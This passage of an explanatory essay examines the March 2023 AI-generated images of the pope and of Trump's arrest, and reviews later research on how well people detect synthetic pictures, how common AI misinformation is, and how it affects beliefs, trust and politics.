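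Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made the most systematic version of the skeptical case later that year, in *Misinformation reloaded?*. Responding to the claim that generative AI would flood the world with falsehoods, they argued that extra supply matters only if misinformation is scarce or people want more of it than they can find, and that neither is true. Misinformation is already plentiful and usually free, yet the average internet user consumes very little. Most of the consumption comes from a small group of very active people who are strongly partisan or have low trust in institutions. Consumption is therefore limited by demand, and also by attention, since only so many things can go viral at once.

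They gave a similar answer to the claim that AI makes misinformation more convincing. Photoshop had let people make realistic fakes for decades, and most people get most of their news from a few mainstream outlets, where they would not see the improved fakes. They estimated that, because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news before the balance tipped toward misinformation.

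A successful falsehood needs little technology, as an earlier fake story about the pope showed. In October 2016 a website called WTOE 5 News published a few paragraphs of made-up text saying that Francis had endorsed Trump for president, a far more important claim than what the pope was wearing. According to Poynter, the story got more engagement on Facebook than any other election story, true or false, in the last three months of the campaign.

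The puffer jacket fits the demand argument less well. People came across the picture while scrolling and found it funny; they weren't angry partisans looking for false news about the pope. If the large demand for amusing pictures of celebrities counts, then demand offers little protection, because a picture that people share for fun can still leave them with a false belief. Simon, Altay and Mercier are more persuasive about political falsehoods, where people do seem to pick what suits them. They also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with strong news media, and that AI could do more damage elsewhere. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay later made the same case about voting.

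Simon, Altay and Mercier disagree with Gregory about the liar's dividend less than it seems. They accept that dismissing real evidence as fake can work to a limited extent. But they deny that the tactic depends on AI, and point out that by 2017 Trump was questioning the "Access Hollywood" tape, a genuine recording of him. In their view, whether a denial works depends mostly on partisanship and on how much people already trust the person making it. They add that excessive warnings about AI can reduce trust in accurate news. Altay and Acerbi cite an experiment in which warnings about deepfakes made people more skeptical of both real and fake videos. If that is right, some of the distrust that Gregory feared came from people repeating his warning, though this doesn't make the warning wrong.

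### Why the pope fooled more people than Trump

People who saw the episode as a turning point took the pope picture as proof that the technology could now fool almost anyone. Skeptics thought the Trump pictures proved that people still caught the fakes that mattered.

The best-known figure for the pope picture comes from a poll by Hank Green, a popular science communicator. Mahadevan reported that nearly half of the 240,000 users who responded had been fooled. The respondents were people who came across Green's poll and chose to answer, and they were probably younger and more often online than the public. People who had been fooled may also have been keener to respond, or less willing to admit it. A bigger sample fixes neither problem, so we cannot use the poll to estimate what share of viewers believed the picture. It does show that over 100,000 people said they had, which is enough to justify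 "mass-level". There seems to be no comparable poll about the Trump pictures, so Mahadevan's statement that they fooled fewer people is an impression, though probably a correct one.

Mike Caulfield, a researcher at the University of Washington, offered Warzel an explanation of the difference, which Smithsonian Magazine also quoted. He said people apply two quick tests to a picture, usually without noticing: whether the event would happen (the plausibility heuristic) and whether the picture looks authentic (the style heuristic).

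Trump's arrest was plausible in one sense, since he had announced the date himself. But the arrest of a former president would have consequences that anybody could see. Caulfield said he would ask why he was looking at this image when Twitter's trending topics, the newspapers and the networks had nothing about it. That lack of coverage is enough to show the image is fake, and noticing it takes no skill. A viewer who went on to the style test would also have found many errors, including the wrong number of legs.

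The lack of news coverage is no evidence that the pope picture is fake, because newspapers don't usually report what coat someone is wearing. People can only ask whether the pope would wear such a stylish one, and as Caulfield said, almost nobody has any expertise in that. So they "fall back on the style heuristic", and on a phone the picture looked fine. They conclude "maybe", which is enough for someone who only wants a moment's amusement.

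What people knew about popes tended to make the jacket more believable. Broderick and Vincent both mentioned that Francis had once blessed or signed a Lamborghini. Vincent added that the Vatican had once had to deny that the pope, then Benedict XVI, wore Prada shoes. Someone who knew more about Francis might have hesitated. In The Irish Times (2023), Breda O'Brien argued that the jacket represented the kind of showy consumerism he preached against. But one commenter on the Ars Technica forums had read that same day that Francis was frugal and still thought the picture was real.

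Vincent added a reason why the style test works badly for celebrities. Midjourney's pictures usually had perfect lighting, glossy surfaces, saturated colors and dramatic poses, a look he called hyperrealism. A photograph of a neighbor in that style would seem strange, but photographers and publicists have produced so many polished pictures of famous people that these "often already look fake", so a synthetic one fits in. Broderick thought this was especially true of the pope. Vincent also had in mind a picture of Emmanuel Macron running through tear gas. His argument is a good explanation of why celebrity fakes did well that month. But it can't explain why the picture of the pope fooled more people than the ones of Trump, since Trump is photographed at least as much.

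Caulfield's explanation is the most convincing, but the comparison can't prove it, because the two cases differed in almost every way. The Trump pictures had worse flaws. They came from a thread whose caption mentioned "making pictures", while the pope picture appeared on Twitter with only the caption "OKAAYYY", which Broderick thought was casual enough to stop people thinking about it. Trump's opponents and supporters both had reasons to check. Tama Leaver, an internet researcher interviewed by SBS, thought people were less guarded because the pope picture was trivial. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

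If Caulfield is right, though, people saw through the arrest pictures mainly because the news coverage a real arrest would bring was missing, and they needed no special talent for spotting fakes. That protection disappears when the event is real. Warzel, who doubted the panic, predicted that fakes would deceive people most when something newsworthy happened out of sight of cameras. The news would confirm the event, and with no genuine pictures for comparison, viewers would have only the style test, which Vincent expected to become steadily less useful. US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in these circumstances in January 2026, and *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes how politicians in several countries shared synthetic pictures of him in custody.

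## What the evidence since 2023 shows

Much of the argument between the two camps was about four factual questions: whether people can recognize AI pictures, how much misinformation AI produces, whether fakes change beliefs or events, and whether they weaken trust in real photographs. Researchers have since studied all four, but they know far more about the first two than the last two.

### Recognizing AI pictures

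James Vincent expected fakes to become steadily more believable, while skeptics took comfort from how many people had seen through the arrest pictures. Within weeks, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not always believing*, tested 50 people on a mix of 244 photographs and 151 Midjourney v5 fakes, chosen because they did not look wrong at first glance. Each participant judged 100 images with no time limit and got 61.3 percent right on average, where guessing would give about 50. Participants mistook 44.2 percent of the fakes for photographs and a third of the photographs for fakes. People who had used image generators did only slightly better.

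Later tests produced scores from barely above chance to 85 percent. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) covers a week of play on a Microsoft online quiz in August 2024, with pictures from Midjourney v6, DALL-E 3 and other generators. About 12,500 people made 287,000 judgments and were right 62 percent of the time. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports judgments collected earlier in 2024 from 37,568 people, who recognized 76 percent of the fakes and 74 percent of the real photographs. That is a good result, because the researchers had picked the 450 most convincing fakes from more than 3,000 and excluded from the count any image that over 90 percent of people judged correctly.

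People scored highest on some of the newest images. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 adults judged real portraits and fakes made by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, with an average accuracy of 85.2 percent. But in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged only 54 percent on difficult Midjourney cases.

Comparing these scores by date would not show a reliable trend, because the researchers chose their pictures so differently. Pavão wanted hard cases, while Kim and Kim used only faces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI content has become harder to tell from real content and that people often do no better than chance with deepfakes. That is probably right about the best pictures a careful user can make, but Kim and Kim's result suggests that people have some ability to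 spot ordinary ones.

Software gives better evidence of a trend, because a detector stays the same while the pictures change. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested six detectors and AI models on pictures posted on X (formerly Twitter). One specialized detector caught about 75 percent of the fakes from early 2023 but only 39 percent of those from late 2025, and all six did worse on the later pictures. People can learn new clues and a fixed detector cannot, so human accuracy may not have fallen as far. Newer AI models can do much better on easier material. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the best model scored 92.8 percent on the same portraits that people had judged.

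Those human scores fell with age, from 88.5 percent for people in their twenties to 65.9 percent for people in their sixties. Kim and Kim found that accuracy fell faster with age on phones than on computers. These results complicate the skeptics' point about the third-person effect, because a 25-year-old who thinks that older strangers are easier to fool is right on average, at least with portraits. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports that people overrate themselves, based on a test of 125 participants. But in Kim and Kim's larger sample, more confident people were also more accurate.

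The tests don't explain much about why the pope fooled more people than Trump did. Fakes showing groups were no easier to catch than fakes showing one person, even though a crowd, such as the police officers around Trump, might give Midjourney more chances to get a limb wrong. Kamali and colleagues' participants caught 73.4 percent of fakes showing candid groups and 77.2 percent of fakes showing one full figure.

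All these experiments also remove most of what Mike Caulfield thought people relied on. Without a caption or any news to compare, participants can judge only by a picture's style and whatever seems odd in the scene. Peng, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Synthetic Realities*, examined photorealistic AI pictures that enthusiasts had posted between July 2022 and August 2023. Fewer than 9 percent had visible production flaws, but about 60 percent combined people or things in unrealistic ways. Even then, asking whether a scene made sense would have caught more fakes than counting fingers. In a fairer test, researchers would put fakes with captions into an ordinary feed without telling people to look for them. They would have to repeat the test every year with pictures chosen the same way.

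### How much misinformation comes from AI

Sam Gregory worried about large numbers of believable fakes, and Simon, Altay and Mercier replied that misinformation was already plentiful without AI. *The spread of synthetic media on X* (Corsi, Marino and Wong, 2024) provides the first useful count, and it covers the period of the episode itself. Corsi, Marino and Wong found 556 tweets that Community Notes had identified as synthetic between December 2022 and September 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. Such tweets' share of all tweets with notes rose almost fivefold from February to March 2023, to just over 0.6 percent, and then settled at about 0.2 percent over the summer. The researchers attribute the March peak largely to Midjourney v5, and name the pope and Trump pictures as examples.

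March 2023 was a brief spike by share of noted tweets, although views began to climb again after April. Most of the tweets were not political. Corsi and colleagues give the non-political share as 59.3 percent in their findings but 77 percent in their discussion. The higher figure is probably a slip, since 76.4 percent of the tweets contained images rather than videos.

Fact-checkers' records from the same year show a similar pattern. For *AMMeBa*, Dufour and colleagues (2024) had people classify images from a large collection of published fact checks. AI images became common among them only in 2023, after the press had been warning about them for some time. When the data ended that November, most of the images still relied on simple methods, mainly attaching a false story to a genuine picture.

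Putting a misleading caption on a real picture was still the most common method in the newest count, at 60.2 percent, but AI's share had grown. Chrysidis and colleagues collected 66,135 notes about misleading images on X, up to January 2026. Edited pictures accounted for 23.3 percent of the notes and AI-generated ones for 16.3 percent. The team used an AI model to sort the notes, and its labels for AI images agreed with a manual check 91 percent of the time.

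The 16.3 percent is not directly comparable with Corsi and colleagues' 0.2 percent, which was a share of all noted tweets, including those with no picture. A rough conversion using counts in the supplement to *The Synthetic Media Shift* puts AI images and videos together at about 1.2 percent of all notes that marked a post as misleading, even though the researchers could not include deleted posts. That share is still small, but it is several times the level of summer 2023.

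AI pictures got more than their share of attention. They were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1 percent of posts as among all noted posts, while miscaptioned pictures were slightly underrepresented. People tended to like the AI pictures without replying or reposting. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, compared AI-made and other falsehoods among 91,452 misleading posts on X. The AI-made ones were more often entertaining and, on average, slightly less believable and less harmful, which makes the typical AI fake on X more like the pope image than the arrest images.

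These figures support Simon, Altay and Mercier on the total amount of misinformation, but their argument gets weaker as AI's share grows. Volunteers also cannot flag a fake that nobody recognizes, and notes do not measure AI pictures in general. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites an estimate that roughly 12 percent of the images in X posts about the 2024 US presidential election came from AI, whether or not they misled anyone. To settle the question, researchers would need a random sample of what people see on several platforms, but X is the only large one with public notes going back to 2023.

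### Effects on beliefs and events

A fake that "measurably disrupts real life" appeared within two months, sooner than Alex Mahadevan had expected. On 22 May 2023 a picture of black smoke beside a building, supposedly the Pentagon, spread on Twitter, helped by accounts that had paid for verification badges. Nick Waters of Bellingcat pointed out that a fence in the picture melted into the crowd barriers, a typical sign of AI. The local fire department said there had been no explosion, but the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had already dipped by about 0.3 percent. It recovered within minutes.

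*Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Imanpour and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of tangible harm from AI images. It narrowly meets Mahadevan's definition. The timing strongly suggests that the picture caused the dip, and anyone who sold at the bottom lost money. But Mahadevan was also right about the quick scrutiny, since an explosion in Arlington is as easy to check as an arrest in Manhattan.

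Many people expected AI fakes to do the most harm in elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. Some Venezuelan journalists, for example, had used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI. This supports the false-alarm view, but the database contains only cases that journalists noticed, and a fake may have had an effect even if similar content could have been made without AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a Louisiana mayoral candidate who partly blamed a deepfake advertisement for his defeat, but a losing candidate's own explanation is not strong evidence.

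Some newer fakes are harder to check than the Pentagon picture. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists synthetic group portraits that linked Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and other public figures to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Nobody would expect news coverage of an old private gathering, so its absence proves as little as it did with the pope's coat. Wu and colleagues also note that one current generator can keep five people looking the same from picture to picture, a feature Higgins did not have when he made his fifty images. Two pictures that agree with each other are therefore now weak evidence that either is real.

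The capture of Nicolás Maduro is a closer test of Charlie Warzel's prediction about events out of sight of cameras. Trump announced the capture on 3 January 2026 and several hours later posted a photograph of Maduro, blindfolded, aboard an American warship. Until then, the only pictures of Maduro in custody were synthetic, although the news of his capture was true.

Warzel was right about the circumstances and the sharing, but it is less clear how much the pictures deceived people. Those who believed the pictures of Maduro's capture were right that the United States had captured him, and wrong only about what it had looked like. That error matters little if the picture shows him walking between two agents. It would matter a great deal in a dispute about how soldiers had treated a prisoner or how many civilians had died, where a false picture could decide what people believed before a real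 one appeared.

Nobody in these cases measured what viewers believed before and after seeing the images. An experiment could show some people a fake image of a real but unseen event, show others only the news reports, and ask both groups about the details a week later. Effects on elections are harder to isolate because voters encounter so much other information.

### Trust in real pictures

Gregory was more worried that people would lose trust in all images, which would also increase the liar's dividend. The best test of this is *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned from text or video about a real scandal involving a politician. Some then read a made-up response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation.

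When the report was text, the lie raised support for the politician, even among opponents, and did so more than an apology or silence. It had little effect when the report was video, and it did not reduce general trust in the media. The liar's dividend was therefore real but limited, and Simon, Altay and Mercier could fairly point out that denying a written report requires no AI. However, the researchers ran the experiments before Midjourney v5 was released, when few people had seen a convincing AI fake, and video may now be less effective against such lies. They also did not test still photographs, the type of image people were shown in March 2023.

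In a prominent real case in August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a crowd greeting his opponent, Kamala Harris, at an airport in Detroit. Thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it, so reporters could easily refute him. Their refutation does not show whether his supporters believed him.

The recognition tests offer indirect evidence that people reject real photographs. Participants wrongly called about a third of real photographs fake in the 2023 experiment with v5, and about a quarter in Kamali and colleagues' test. Kim and Kim's participants rejected only about one real portrait in seven. In Roca and colleagues' quiz, the three images that people misjudged most were all real. Only 12.6 percent recognized a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan as genuine, probably because its colors and seemingly frozen helicopter blades looked artificial.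 But a quiz about fakes makes people suspicious, and there is no comparable score from before image generators existed.

Repeating Schiff, Schiff and Bueno's experiments on today's public, using photographs, would show whether the liar's dividend has grown. So far, the evidence supports Gregory's claim that the problem exists more than his view of how large it is.

### Openly artificial pictures from politicians

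In 2023 both camps worried mainly about fakes that pass for photographs. Few foresaw how readily politicians would post pictures that hardly anyone could take for real. In an early example, the same week as Higgins's thread, Trump posted the picture of himself kneeling in prayer, with fingers missing. On 2 May 2025, eleven days after Francis died, he posted an AI image of himself enthroned in papal robes, and the White House shared it. The Catholic bishops of New York State asked him not to mock them. Trump said he had nothing to do with making the image and that Catholics had loved it.

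Nobody needed a fact check to know that the picture of Trump as pope was fake. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite two terms that other researchers use for this kind of material: "soft fakes", in which the use of AI is obvious and deliberate, and "deep roasts", which mock an opponent. Such pictures express admiration or contempt and make no factual claim to correct. Matthew Groh, one of Kamali's co-authors, had predicted something like this to Kellogg Insight. He did not expect a flood of photorealistic fakes in 2025, but said that "a deluge of AI slop", meaning low-quality AI content in bulk, was "a different matter".

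Ordinary candidates have also taken up AI, for text as much as for pictures. Gueorguieva and colleagues ran detection software on websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 candidates for American offices between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content increased significantly, challengers used more of it than incumbents, and campaigns often did not disclose it. Nearly half the states have laws on AI in elections, but most cover only "materially deceptive" content, which presumably excludes soft fakes. Candidates in those states did not use measurably less AI overall, though there was a modest difference in federal races.

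The White House has also used AI pictures to comment on arrests. In March 2025 it posted a cartoon, in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, of a weeping woman whom immigration officers had detained. The woman and her arrest were real, but the image was clearly not a photograph. On 22 January 2026 the White House went further and posted an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer whom federal agents had arrested over a protest at a church in Minnesota. She looked composed in the version that the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had already posted, but the White House's version showed her sobbing.

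This picture had none of the faults that showed Higgins's images were fake. The arrest had happened, newspapers were reporting it, and most of the image was a genuine photograph, so the picture would have passed both of Caulfield's tests. People discovered the change only because Noem had already published the original. Kaelan Dorr, the White House deputy communications director, responded that "the memes will continue", although nothing in the picture marked it as a meme.
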